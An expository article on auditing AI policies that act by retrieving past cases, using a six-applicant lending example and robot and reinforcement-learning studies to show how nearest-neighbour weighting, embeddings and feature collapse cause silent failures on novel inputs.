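# Auditing AI systems that decide by retrieving past cases, and their failures on novel inputs

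## How a policy that retrieves past cases works, and what an audit asks of it

Case-based reasoning is a method in artificial intelligence that handles a new problem by finding a similar past one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, trace the method to Roger Schank's theory of human memory. They identify the first such program as CYRUS, which Janet Kolodner built in Schank's group at Yale in the early 1980s. CYRUS answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. From 1990, the aerospace company Lockheed used a case-based system to decide which aircraft parts to heat-treat together in a large oven, a job that had previously depended on the experience of a few people. The method is now used in robots that imitate human demonstrations, in game-playing programs, and in agents built on large language models,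 the text-generating neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT.

A policy is a rule that takes a situation and returns an action. A retrieval-based policy searches a store of past situations for ones that resemble the present one, then reuses or adapts what someone did in them. Many other policies are neural networks. Training changes only their numerical weights, and there are millions of these, which nobody can interpret one by one. A person can open and inspect the past cases that a retrieval-based policy stores, which is the main reason people call such systems auditable. In an audit, someone other than the system examines why it made its decisions, whether they were right and where it will fail.

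### Cases, distances and neighbours

A case is a stored record of a situation, the action taken in it and, where known, the outcome. *A General Retrieval-Augmented Generation Framework for Multimodal Case-Based Reasoning Applications* (2025) writes a case as a triple (P, S, R), for problem, solution and result. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, add metadata, such as the time and origin of the record. An auditor will usually want this metadata. The cases together form the case base, which papers on language-model agents tend to call the memory.

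A lender with six past applicants has a case base small enough to work through by hand. Incomes and debts are in thousands.

| Case | Income | Debt | Decision | Outcome | Distance from (31, 6) | Distance from (300, 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 5 | approved | repaid | 1.4 | 306 |
| B | 32 | 6 | approved | defaulted | 1.0 | 304 |
| C | 60 | 10 | approved | repaid | 29.3 | 278 |
| D | 28 | 20 | refused | none | 14.3 | 301 |
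| E | 55 | 40 | refused | none | 41.6 | 269 |
| F | 80 | 15 | approved | repaid | 49.8 | 258 |

To use these cases, the policy needs a similarity measure, a rule that scores how alike two situations are. It can use straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in income and debt. The k nearest neighbours are the k stored cases closest to the present situation by this measure. Suppose k is three and the policy follows the majority outcome. An applicant with an income of 31 and a debt of 6 has B, A and D as neighbours, at distances 1.0, 1.4 and 14.3. Two of those three applicants got their loan, so the policy approves this one.

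Another applicant earns 300,000 and owes 150,000. The nearest cases are F, E and C, at distances of 258, 269 and 278. The vote is again two to one and the policy again approves, although no stored applicant earns more than 80,000 or owes more than 40,000. The policy followed its procedure correctly, because it always retrieves the three nearest of its six stored cases, however distant they are. An input like this one, from a different source or range than the stored cases, is called an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, or a novel input.

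Distance is easy to calculate when each applicant is described by two numbers. A camera image contains many thousands, and two photographs of the same door can differ in nearly every pixel. Most recent systems therefore use a neural network to turn each situation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similarity can be measured as distance or angle. In *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026) tested a nearest-neighbour policy on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. It succeeded in 91.7% of attempts with embeddings and 57.2% with raw pixels. However, the numbers in an embedding have no names, unlike income and debt.

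### Retrieve, reuse, revise, retain

Aamodt and Plaza's description of the process as a cycle of four steps is still the standard one.

Retrieval takes a description of the new problem, often incomplete, and returns the stored case that matches it best. In most systems of that period, people wrote the similarity measure by hand. Some, such as the classifier PROTOS, also used general knowledge of the field to justify matching features that were not identical. Bergmann and colleagues (2025) note that this approach has typically suited well-defined, bounded problems and required a lot of engineering effort.

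Reuse turns the old solution into one for the new case. In simple classification, the program copies the old answer. Otherwise it adapts the solution, either by using rules to adjust it for the differences between the two cases or by taking the method that produced it and rerunning that method on the new facts. The applicant at (31, 6) gets the same yes as A if the program copies, but might get a yes with a smaller loan if it adapts, since this applicant owes slightly more than A did.

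Revision tests the proposed solution and repairs it if it fails. CHEF, a program that planned recipes, ran each new recipe through an internal model of cooking. If a goal failed, it worked out why and added steps to prevent the failure. Few fields have a model that good, so the test usually happens outside the system, sometimes much later. Aamodt and Plaza mention medical treatments whose results take months to appear. They write that the system can store such a case in the meantime but has to mark it as not yet evaluated. The result of a loan can take years to appear, and there is never one for refused applicants like D and E.

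Retention adds new cases, including failures, to the case base and may also change how much each feature counts in later matching. Because this changes the policy over time, an auditor who wants to reproduce a decision from March needs the case base and the similarity measure as they stood in March.

Many recent systems run only part of the cycle. A robot working from a fixed set of demonstrations retrieves and reuses them but never retains new ones. A system's fallback is what it does when it declines to act on retrieved cases. The lender above has no fallback, and many later systems also lack one, but some early systems had one. CASEY, which diagnosed heart disease, tried past patients' cases first and switched to a slower causal model of the heart when they gave no correct answer.

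### From retrieved cases to an action

Whatever turns the retrieved cases into the final action is the adaptation step, and current systems differ more here than anywhere else.

The simplest of these policies copy past actions. *Case-Based Reasoning for Better Generalization in Textual Reinforcement Learning* (Atzeni, Murugesan and colleagues, 2021) describes one such agent for text-based games, in which the player reads a description and answers with a command. For each command the game currently allows, the agent looks up the stored context most like the present one. If the match scores above a threshold, the agent uses the old command as a template and fills in the objects now at hand. If this produces no valid command, a neural network chooses instead, so this is one of the designs that have a fallback.

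Robot actions are numbers, so a robot can average them. Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, embed the camera image, find the nearest frames from human demonstrations and average the accompanying actions, giving closer frames more weight. They state their assumption that similar observations call for similar actions. Grachev and colleagues store about 137,000 moments from 1,693 demonstrations, each with the short run of movements that followed it. Their distance measure combines the images with the state of the robot's body, the wording of the instruction, the time elapsed and the recent history. Success drops to 78.6% when the robot replays only the single nearest demonstration instead of averaging. However, averaging makes an action slightly harder to trace to past cases, because the arm then makes a movement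 that no demonstrator made.

An average cannot fall outside the range of the values that go into it. Adang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training-free Behavior Cloning* that non-negative weights can never reconstruct a situation that lies outside the retrieved ones. In the lender example, no average of the six applicants has an income above 80, so none resembles the applicant who earns 300.

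Another design uses stored values to estimate how well each available action has turned out in similar situations, then takes the best. *Neural Episodic Control* (Pritzel, Uria and colleagues, 2017) did this for Atari video games. Its agent keeps a separate memory for each action, with up to 500,000 entries in each. It embeds the current screen, finds the 50 nearest entries in every memory, averages their values and takes the action with the highest average.

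This design changes the lender's decision. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1, a default −5 and a refusal 0. The three approved cases nearest to (31, 6) are B, A and C, with a mean value of (−5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = −1. This is less than the value of refusing, so the policy refuses. The case base and the distances are the same as before, but B's default, which did not affect the vote, now causes the refusal. For the applicant at (300, 150), the nearest approved cases are F, C and B, and the mean is again −1. If A had been closer than B, the mean would have been 1 and the policy would have approved the loan. The policy therefore refuses someone earning 300,000 because B is two units nearer than A, although A and B both earn only about 30,000.

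The stored values are also running estimates rather than exact records of past rewards. In *Neural Episodic Control*, each new value is the sum of the rewards from the next hundred steps and the memory's own estimate of all rewards after that. Later experience and training then change the entries in place. The values an auditor finds may therefore differ noticeably from the rewards the agent received in any particular game.

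A language model can also perform the adaptation step. The system puts the retrieved cases into the prompt as text, and the model writes the action. According to *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026), this is how most current work on language-model agents uses past cases. *Beyond Experience Retrieval* (2026) describes one such system for mathematics problems. A text encoder embeds the new problem, and the system picks the three past problems whose embeddings point in the most similar direction. It cuts each down to the problem statement, key steps and final answer, sometimes with a tag for whether the answer was right, and adds them to the prompt.

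That set-up is a simplified form of an agent by Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, who write the whole policy as one formula:

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c), summed over the cases c in M

The left side is the probability of action a in situation s, given the case base M. On the right, μ is the probability that the system retrieves case c, and p is the probability that the language model, shown that case, writes action a. An auditor can examine μ by listing the cases the system retrieved, but p depends on an entire language model. For the applicant at (31, 6), the prompt would contain B, A and D. With that same list of cases, the model might follow the two approvals, count B's default against the applicant, or give little weight to any of the cases and rely on what it learned about lending in training.

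### Four questions for an audit

An audit of a retrieval-based policy has four questions to answer:

- Which cases produced this decision?
- Were they good cases?
- Was the similarity relevant to the decision?
- Where will the policy fail?

The voting policy approved the applicant at (31, 6) based on cases B, A and D, which anyone can confirm with a pocket calculator. It is harder to judge whether these were good cases to use. A repaid, B defaulted, and D has no outcome. With one success and one failure, the approval has weaker support than the two-to-one vote suggests.

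A case can be close by a given distance measure without being relevant. Aamodt and Plaza describe a physician whose new patient brings to mind one from two weeks earlier, and they specify that the reminder came from the symptoms and not, say, the patient's hair colour. A distance measure does not ensure that the features it compares are relevant. Suppose the lender instead compares applicants by the ratio of debt to income. The applicant at (300, 150) has a ratio of 0.50. The two nearest cases are now D and E, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.73, while B and F tie for third with ratios of 0.19, and the policy refuses the applicant it had approved. Both measures are reasonable, and choosing between them takes knowledge of lending that the list of neighbours does not supply.

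The last question is about decisions the policy has not yet made, so details of past decisions can't fully answer it. In a log that records only neighbours and votes, the two approvals look alike. Recording the distances helps a good deal, because 258 stands out beside 1.0. But D voted on the first applicant from a distance of 14.3, and nothing in the case base determines how distant a neighbour can be and still count.

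### Interpretable by design

Many researchers consider retrieval interpretable by design because the computation itself is the explanation, so no second tool has to reconstruct it afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of open problems in the field, attributes the appeal to the way people already reason. An ornithologist identifies a bird by comparing it with known species, and a model that reasons the same way can explain itself in the same terms. In medicine, *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) values such models because they help show which past patients the current one resembles. It recommends using real patients as the stored examples so that a doctor can pull up their records. In robotics, Adang and colleagues rate the interpretability of retrieval policies as "High" and that of learned policies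 as "Opaque". They also stress that an engineer can revise a retrieval policy by editing its demonstrations, whereas a deleted demonstration continues to influence a neural network until someone updates the network.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) makes the most ambitious claim about tracing decisions, for a language-model agent with a case memory. The system writes every model call, tool use and safety check to logs that it never overwrites, and Brady argues that this lets an operator reconstruct any decision afterwards. The evidence is one installation with one operator over 23 days, which Brady offers only as an illustration. Such logs record what the language model received and what it wrote, but not how the model got from one to the other. The earlier *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (2017) built a neural network that compares each input with learned typical examples,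 and claims only that the design lets one "partially trace" the path to a classification.

The main objection is that the similarity measure may itself be opaque. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) argues that users who cannot see why two cases count as similar will hardly accept one as an explanation of the other. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) classes nearest-neighbour methods as transparent only under certain conditions. If k is very large, no person can follow the calculation, and if the features or the distance measure are complex, only the procedure itself remains transparent.

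Learned embeddings fail the second of those conditions almost by definition. *Interpretable Machine Learning* shows that learning a distance and learning an embedding are mathematically the same: d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖, where φ maps inputs to embeddings. When φ is a deep network, the system still has an opaque part, which now chooses the neighbours instead of the action. The same survey notes that nearest neighbours may represent their class poorly, in which case reasoning from them may not be interpretable either.

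In *LLsiM*, Lenz, Hoffmann and Bergmann (2025) tested language models as judges of similarity in three domains where people had already written measures by hand. Scores taken directly from the model did not agree well with the hand-written rankings. When the model instead configured a measure, its rankings came close to the experts'. This is mildly encouraging because a person can read a configured measure, but the tests covered only domains where experts had already written one. In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) rewrite nearest-neighbour classifiers as neural networks so that explanation tools made for neural networks will work on them. Their work suggests that a list of neighbours is not enough of an explanation.

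The adaptation step raises the same difficulty. Adang and colleagues' own method, for example, blends retrieved demonstrations using weights that can be negative, then adds a correction fitted to the data. An engineer can list every demonstration that contributed to a movement, but it is less clear how to interpret one with a weight of, say, −0.4, and the correction can't be traced to any single demonstration.

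The claim is strongest for a system like the six-case lender, which has named features, a distance anyone can compute and a vote among the three nearest cases. If an embedding replaces the features, the auditor can no longer say why these cases were retrieved and not others. If a language model replaces the vote, the auditor can say which cases were in the prompt, but not which of them produced the decision. *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Goyal, Friesen and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that is even harder to audit. One trained network decides which past episodes to consult and compresses what it finds into lists of numbers, and another network uses those to choose the action. The agent retrieves past cases at every step, but a reader can't follow how it chooses them or how it uses them.

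## Theory: what similarity means far from every stored case

The six-case lender approved an applicant with an income of 300 because it gave each of the three nearest cases one vote, however distant they were. Giving closer cases more weight, as policies that average stored actions or values often do, does not solve the problem. The usual weights depend on how the distances to the retrieved cases compare with one another, so they can be the same whether the closest case is one unit away or a thousand.

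### Three weighting rules

Each rule starts from the distance d between the present situation and a stored case, and turns it into a score k(d) that shrinks as the distance grows. It then divides each score by the total of all the scores, so that the weights add up to one, and uses the weights to average the stored actions:

wᵢ = k(dᵢ) / Σⱼ k(dⱼ)

action = Σᵢ wᵢ · aᵢ

The rules differ only in the choice of k:

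- Exponential weights use k(d) = e^(−d). Visual Imitation through Nearest Neighbors (VINN), the robot policy of Pari and colleagues, works this way.
- Inverse-squared-distance weights use k(d) = 1 / (d² + δ). Pritzel and colleagues chose them for Neural Episodic Control, with δ = 0.001, which keeps the score finite when d is zero.
- Squared-exponential weights, also called Gaussian weights, use k(d) = e^(−d²).

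Suppose three stored cases lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, and their recorded actions are speeds of 10, 20 and 30. The table gives the weights on the three cases, in that order, for situations further and further to the right.

| Present situation | Exponential | Inverse-squared | Squared-exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.08, 0.18, 0.73 | 0.00, 0.05, 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.26, 0.33, 0.41 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |
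| 100 | 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.00, 0.00, 1.00 |

The exponential weights are the same for every situation beyond 2. Moving from 3 to 100 adds 97 to all three distances, which multiplies all three scores by e^(−97), and the division cancels that factor. In more than one dimension, the weights change at first, but as the situation moves away in a fixed direction, they approach values that depend only on that direction.

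Inverse-squared weights depend on the ratios between distances. For a situation at 3, the furthest case is three times as far away as the nearest. For one at 100, the distances are 100, 99 and 98, which are almost equal, so each case gets about a third of the weight. Squared-exponential weights depend on the differences between squared distances, which grow as the situation moves away from the cases. The nearest case therefore gets almost all the weight, even though it is only slightly nearer than the others.

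At 100, the three rules recommend speeds of 25.8, 20.1 and 30.0. All three lie within the range of the stored actions and look like ordinary outputs. If the stored pattern continued, with the speed rising by 10 per unit, the right speed would be 1,010. Nothing in the three cases shows whether the pattern continues.

Pritzel and colleagues chose their weighting rule to avoid putting all the weight on one entry when every neighbour is far away, which they note a Gaussian rule would do. This is a sensible protection against a single odd record. On a novel input, though, the estimated value of each action drifts towards the plain average of its 50 nearest entries, and the agent still takes the action with the highest estimate.

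The weights can also depend on the choice of units. For the applicant at (300, 150), exponential weights give the nearest case, F, more than 0.9999 of the total. If the lender records money in tens of thousands instead of thousands, every distance shrinks tenfold and F's weight falls to 0.67. The 0.9999 therefore reflects little more than the choice of unit, though an auditor might take it for strong evidence. Inverse-squared weights barely change with the units, because the ratios between distances stay the same.

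Dividing the exponential scores by their total removes the information about how novel an input is. In the example on the line, this total is 0.55 at 3 and about 4 × 10^(−43) at 100. A policy could log the total with almost no overhead, or decline to act when it falls below a threshold.

*Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning* (Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that uses the difference between the situation and the case in another way. The policy retrieves k neighbours and gives a neural network each neighbour's state, its action and the difference between that state and the present one. The network outputs an adjusted action for each neighbour, and the policy combines these actions. This policy outperformed standard imitation learning by 15 to 46% across several sets of simulated control tasks. In the example on the line, such a network could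 in principle learn to add 10 for every unit of difference. However, it learns from the differences between demonstrated states and their own neighbours, which are mostly small. A difference of 98 would itself be a novel input, so there is no particular reason to trust the adjustment.

### Adding without dividing

Economists have studied a rule that leaves out the division. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed it as a model of how people decide when they cannot list the possible outcomes or give them probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2001), in *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions*, developed it at book length. They write a case as (q, a, r), for problem, act and result. For a new problem p and a memory M, the value of an act is

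U(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r), summed over the cases (q, a, r) in M in which the act was a

Here s(p, q) is the similarity of the two problems, between 0 and 1, and u(r) is the utility of the result, positive if it was desirable and negative if it was not. The decision maker chooses the act with the highest U. An act with no history gets the default value of zero. If every past problem is only remotely similar to the present one, every s(p, q) is close to zero, so the value of every act is also close to zero unless the number of cases is enormous.

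*A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* also considers an averaged variant, V, which divides by the total similarity:

V(a) = Σ s(p, q) · u(r) / Σ s(p, q), with V(a) = 0 if the total similarity is zero

V has the same form as the weighting rules above. Its defect is clear when memory holds a single case, with similarity ε to the current problem. U is ε times the utility of that case, so it falls smoothly to zero as ε does. V equals the case's full utility for every ε above zero, then jumps to zero when ε reaches zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler find V more plausible when very similar problems recur often, and less convincing when memory holds only remotely related ones. A retrieval-based policy has only remotely related cases to use when its input is novel.

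The lender example shows how large the gap can be. If similarity is e^(−distance) and the values are still 1 for a repaid loan, −5 for a default and 0 for a refusal, then V(approve) for the applicant at (300, 150) is almost exactly 1, the highest value any loan can have, because F repaid and has nearly all the weight. But U(approve) is about 10^(−112).

A policy that takes the highest U would still approve this loan, because 10^(−112) is greater than the zero for refusing. Leaving out the division keeps the information about distance, but that information can be lost when the acts are compared. The default only helps if some act has a value that does not depend on similarity. Suppose the lender can refer an application to a person and values this at 0.05. The applicant at (300, 150) then goes to a person. An applicant at (80, 16), one unit from F, gets a U(approve) of 0.37 and receives the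 loan. Somebody has to choose the 0.05 by judging how much unfamiliarity to accept.

The choice of zero point also matters more than in standard decision theory, where adding a constant to all utilities doesn't change the decision. In one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's examples, someone has chosen act a ten times for a payoff of 1 each and act b twice for a payoff of 4 each, in equally similar problems. If any payoff above zero counts as good, a scores 10 and b scores 8. If the person expects at least 2, called the aspiration level, payoffs are measured relative to it, so a scores −10 and b scores 4.

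The same example shows the main weakness of summing, which is that an act can score highest because it appears often in memory, not because it worked well. A thousand remote cases with a similarity of 0.01 and a utility of 1 contribute 10, while one close case with a similarity of 0.9 and the same utility contributes 0.9. Although a low total would be good evidence of novelty in a case base of hundreds of thousands of records, a high total would not show that any case was close.

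Another difficulty concerns acts that nobody has tried. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, concede that giving untried acts a value of zero is not very plausible. A buyer who once owned a house in a neighbourhood would judge another house there by that experience, although buying this house is strictly a new act. If acts vary continuously, as prices do, nearly all of them are new. Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore measure similarity between problem-act pairs, s((p, a), (q, b)). This brings the theory closer to robot control, where the exact movement needed has rarely been made before, but it requires a second judgement of similarity, between acts.

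The right default depends on what the system is for. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, derive one for classifiers, which predict a category and a probability for it. They suppose that nature may behave in the worst possible way outside the range of the training data. The prediction with the smallest worst-case error then follows the trained model inside that range and gives every category the same probability outside it:

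p(y | x) = p(y | x, familiar) · P(x is familiar) + uniform · P(x is unfamiliar)

For a lender with two possible outcomes, a uniform distribution gives repayment and default equal probability. With the values above, approving then has an expected value of 0.5 − 2.5 = −2, so the lender refuses. Liu and colleagues note that the uniform assumption is conservative. An unfamiliar pickup truck is more likely to belong with trucks than with birds, and a uniform distribution discards that information. The formula also requires the probability that x is familiar, which is what an auditor was trying to find out.

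Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning*, use a neural network as the default. Their policy finds the nearest stored case, at distance d, and mixes its action with the output of a network:

action = e^(−λd) · a_nearest + (1 − e^(−λd)) · B · g(x)

The network's output g(x) lies between −1 and 1, B is the largest action allowed, and λ controls how fast the stored case's influence fades with distance. With λ = 1, the stored action has 90% of the weight at a distance of 0.1 and 5% at a distance of 3, so absolute distance affects the action. But the network mostly determines the action when the input is unfamiliar, and its weights are the part of the system that an auditor cannot read.

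### When copying the nearest case is safe

There is a real guarantee for copying, and it is short enough to prove here. Let f(x) be the right action in situation x, and suppose it changes by at most L for each unit of distance:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′)

Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and L the Lipschitz constant. If the policy copies the action from the nearest case c, and that action was right for c, it takes action f(c) when the right action is f(x). Its error is |f(x) − f(c)|, which the condition limits to at most L · d(x, c). For a weighted average of actions, the bound is L times the weighted average of the distances. This is never smaller than the nearest-case bound, but averaging smooths out mistakes in individual records.

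Suppose L is 10 on the line with speeds of 10, 20 and 30. At 2.5, the policy copies 30 and is wrong by at most 5. At 100, it also copies 30 and is wrong by at most 980. The guarantee still holds there, but it is useless because it allows the right speed to be anywhere from −950 to 1,010.

The guarantee is useful only if the metric is relevant, meaning that the right action changes slowly with distance, and a stored case is close. The case base alone does not show that the metric is relevant. *Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation* (2021) requires the value of an action, rather than the action itself, to change slowly, and observes that this implies a proper notion of distance, on which nearby situations have similar values. An auditor who relies on the guarantee is therefore assuming that the similarity was relevant to the decision, which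 is one of the main questions of the audit.

The condition fails wherever the right action changes abruptly. A robot approaching an obstacle slightly left of centre should go left, but slightly right of centre it should go right, and no moderate L satisfies the condition for both. A policy that averages the neighbours' actions may drive the robot straight into the obstacle. Pfeifer and colleagues list this kind of blurring among the weaknesses of local methods. The right lending decision also changes abruptly at some points, such as a legal limit on debt.

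A small error in the action can still cause a large loss. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) proves that the average difference between an expert's actions and an imitator's does not in general bound the difference in their results, even if both policies and the environment satisfy Lipschitz conditions. The proof uses a system whose position, between −1 and 1, is multiplied by a constant at every step until it reaches the edge. If the constant is 2, a system that starts at 0 stays there, while one that starts at 0.001 reaches the edge after ten steps. In a system like this, a small early mistake can carry a robot far from every demonstration, where the bound on its next action is much weaker. Errors do not build up this way in a single decision, such as whether to approve a loan.

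To measure how close the stored cases are, Sridhar and colleagues define the most isolated state as the possible situation farthest from its nearest stored case. Adding cases can reduce this distance, D, but never increase it. *REGENT* (2024), which describes an agent that retrieves demonstrations in new environments, uses D to measure how well the demonstrations cover an environment.

Sridhar and colleagues use D to bound the total reward that their policy loses compared with the expert:

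loss ≤ min{ H, H² · |A| · B · (1 − e^(−λD)) }

H is the number of steps in the task and |A| is the size of the action space. According to the paper, ordinary neural networks have no such bound. The bound is weak, though. For a 100-step task, even with |A| and B both equal to 1, the second term is smaller than H only if λD is below about 0.01. With λ = 1, every possible situation would have to lie within about 0.01 of a stored case.

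The bound also assumes that some setting of the mixed policy reproduces the expert exactly. As λ approaches zero, the policy becomes pure copying, so the assumption requires the expert to behave like a nearest-neighbour rule. The bound on the policy's loss also approaches zero because of this requirement, which does not show that copying is perfect. D also depends on a list of possible situations. If the lender's list stops at an income of 100, an applicant with an income of 300 has no effect on D.

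### How many cases are enough

The number of cases needed for close coverage grows exponentially with the number of features. If each feature's range is divided into ten intervals, storing one case for every combination of intervals, or cell, takes ten cases for one feature, a hundred for two and a million for six. Even then, if each of the six ranges runs from 0 to 1, an input can be as far as √6 × 0.1, or about 0.24, from the stored case in its cell. The 137,000 robot moments that Grachev and colleagues store would fill at most 14% of the million cells.

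*Q-learning with Nearest Neighbors* (Shah and Xie, 2018) gives a more precise count of the samples needed by an agent that learns by trial and error, estimating the value of each action from nearby experience. In a well-behaved environment with d dimensions, an agent exploring at random needs on the order of 1/ε^(d+3) samples to reduce its error to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also gives a lower bound of order 1/ε^(d+2), so a better analysis could not remove the exponential growth with d. With six dimensions, halving the error takes about 512 times as many samples by the first formula and 256 times as many by the second.

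*Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation* expresses the trade-off in terms of regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. Over K episodes of H steps each, a nearest-neighbour method in a deterministic environment satisfies

regret ≤ H · N(ε) + 2εLKH

N(ε) is the number of cases needed for every situation to be within ε of at least one. A smaller ε reduces the second term, which comes from treating nearby situations as alike, but increases the first, which comes from having to visit all N(ε) cases.

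These counts are for the worst case, where situations spread over the whole space. Real situations usually fill only part of it. A robot that opens doors never visits most of the positions its joints could take, and incomes and debts tend to rise together. If six features vary along only two underlying directions, a hundred well-placed cases may cover the situations as well as the million would. This helps with ordinary inputs, but a novel input may break the usual pattern, like an applicant with a high income and an unheard-of debt.

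### Distance in many dimensions

An embedding may have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and with that many dimensions distances can become nearly equal, an effect called distance concentration. For two random points, each with n independent coordinates between 0 and 1, the squared difference on one coordinate averages 1/6, so the typical distance is about √(n/6). But the standard deviation of the distance stays close to 0.24, however large n becomes. As n rises from 100 to 10,000, the typical distance grows from 4.1 to 41, so the standard deviation falls from about 6% of the distance to about 0.6%.

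With 1,000 coordinates, the average distance is 12.9, and even the nearest of 137,000 random cases would be less than a tenth closer than that average. Being the nearest case therefore means little. Weights based on inverse squared distance would be almost equal for both familiar and novel inputs.

Irrelevant features are especially harmful. Suppose only two of 100 coordinates matter for the decision. Those two can add at most 2 to the squared distance, while the other 98 add about 16 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8 from case to case. Chance differences in irrelevant features will therefore often determine which case is nearest. Liu and colleagues give a related reason for combining distance-based methods with a neural network. The usual similarity functions cannot adapt to the simpler structure inside high-dimensional data, but a network can learn to extract it.

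The calculation assumes that the coordinates are independent, and in most useful data they are not. If 1,000 numbers all depend smoothly on two underlying quantities, such as the position of a door handle and the angle of the camera, distances behave much as they would in two dimensions. Clusters also prevent concentration, because members of the same cluster stay much closer together than members of different clusters. The success of nearest-neighbour policies on familiar robot tasks is good evidence that their embeddings have this kind of structure. It is weaker evidence about novel inputs, because the network learned that structure from familiar ones. A strange image might land roughly equally far from every cluster, which would be visible in the distances, but it might also land inside a cluster, where its distances could look normal.

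### Feature collapse

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) describes this second possibility, called feature collapse, in which a network gives novel inputs almost the same embeddings as familiar ones. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) explains why it happens. A network that learns to tell categories apart can discard much of its input, and relying on an accidental pattern in the training data may even improve its score on that data. It then cannot detect changes in what it discarded.

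Suppose the lender's network has learned to represent applicants only by their ratio of debt to income. An applicant at (30, 15) and one at (300, 150) both get 0.5, so the distance between them is zero. If the first is in the case base, the policy has an apparently perfect match for the second. Summing instead of dividing does not help, because the similarity is 1. The Lipschitz guarantee does not help either, because if the right decision differs for these two applicants, the actions differ while the distance is zero, and no finite L can satisfy the condition.

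Mukhoti and colleagues showed this effect by training networks on handwritten digits, some deliberately ambiguous, and then giving them pictures of clothing. They measured how densely the digits' embeddings were packed around each new embedding. For two older designs, LeNet and VGG-16, the clothing fell in regions about as dense as the digits did, so density could not distinguish clothing from digits. For a network trained with a constraint on how much it could stretch or shrink distances, the densities for clothing and digits did not overlap.

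That constraint aims at a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, bound:

K_L · d_input(x₁, x₂) ≤ d_embedding(φ(x₁), φ(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d_input(x₁, x₂)

The left side prevents collapse by requiring the distance between two embeddings to be at least K_L times the distance between their inputs. The right side prevents small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the embedding. The debt-to-income ratio violates the left side for any K_L above zero.

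Spectral normalisation is a common way to approach the bound. It limits how much each layer can stretch a difference, and it works with residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input instead of replacing it. If g changes by at most c times as much as its input, with c below 1, the whole layer multiplies the size of any difference by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. These factors multiply across layers. With ten layers and c = 0.5, the bound still allows the network to shrink a difference a thousandfold or enlarge it almost sixtyfold. A network may distort differences much less than this in practice, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

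A good embedding is also not enough if the last step ignores distance. Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on two interlocking crescents of points. A network with layers constrained to preserve distance but an ordinary output layer was still highly confident far from the data. A network with a distance-aware output layer but no constraint was also too confident, because its embeddings had already moved unfamiliar points next to familiar ones. Only a network with both became less confident with distance. This suggests that in a retrieval-based policy, both the embedding and the weighting rule have to preserve distance.

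A deeper objection to the two-sided bound is that it preserves whatever distance someone chose for the inputs. Liu and colleagues require this distance to reflect meaningful differences, which for two sentences would be the difference in meaning, not the number of words changed. Postels and colleagues point out that such a distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data, and that spectral normalisation in effect uses ordinary straight-line distance. For images, this means comparing pixels, which worked much worse than comparing embeddings in the robot policy of Grachev and colleagues. The embeddings did better by ignoring some of the information in the pixels, and a bound tied to pixel distance keeps some of that information.

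Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, found evidence of this drawback. The bi-Lipschitz constraint reduced feature collapse but also made networks less accurate on shifted versions of their data. In one experiment, they trained networks on plain digits and tested them on coloured ones. Their explanation is that a network forced to represent colour may let it influence the answer, although colour has nothing to do with which digit it is. A network that ignores colour classifies the coloured digits more accurately but cannot detect that they are unusual. Ignoring colour is right for reading digits but would be dangerous for a robot that has to stop at a red light and go at a green one. No general rule about preserving distance can distinguish these two situations, because whether colour matters depends on the task.

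### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman reached a similar conclusion in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), where he argued that calling two things similar is meaningless until one specifies the respects in which they are similar. Any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others. At an airport check-in, an onlooker may group suitcases by colour and shape, the pilot by weight, and the passengers by owner and destination, and none of these groupings is wrong.

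The psychologist Amos Tversky, in *Features of Similarity* (1977), turned the dependence on respects into a formula. Write A and B for the sets of features of two things a and b. Their similarity increases with the features they share and decreases with those that only one has:

s(a, b) = θ · f(A and B) − α · f(A but not B) − β · f(B but not A)

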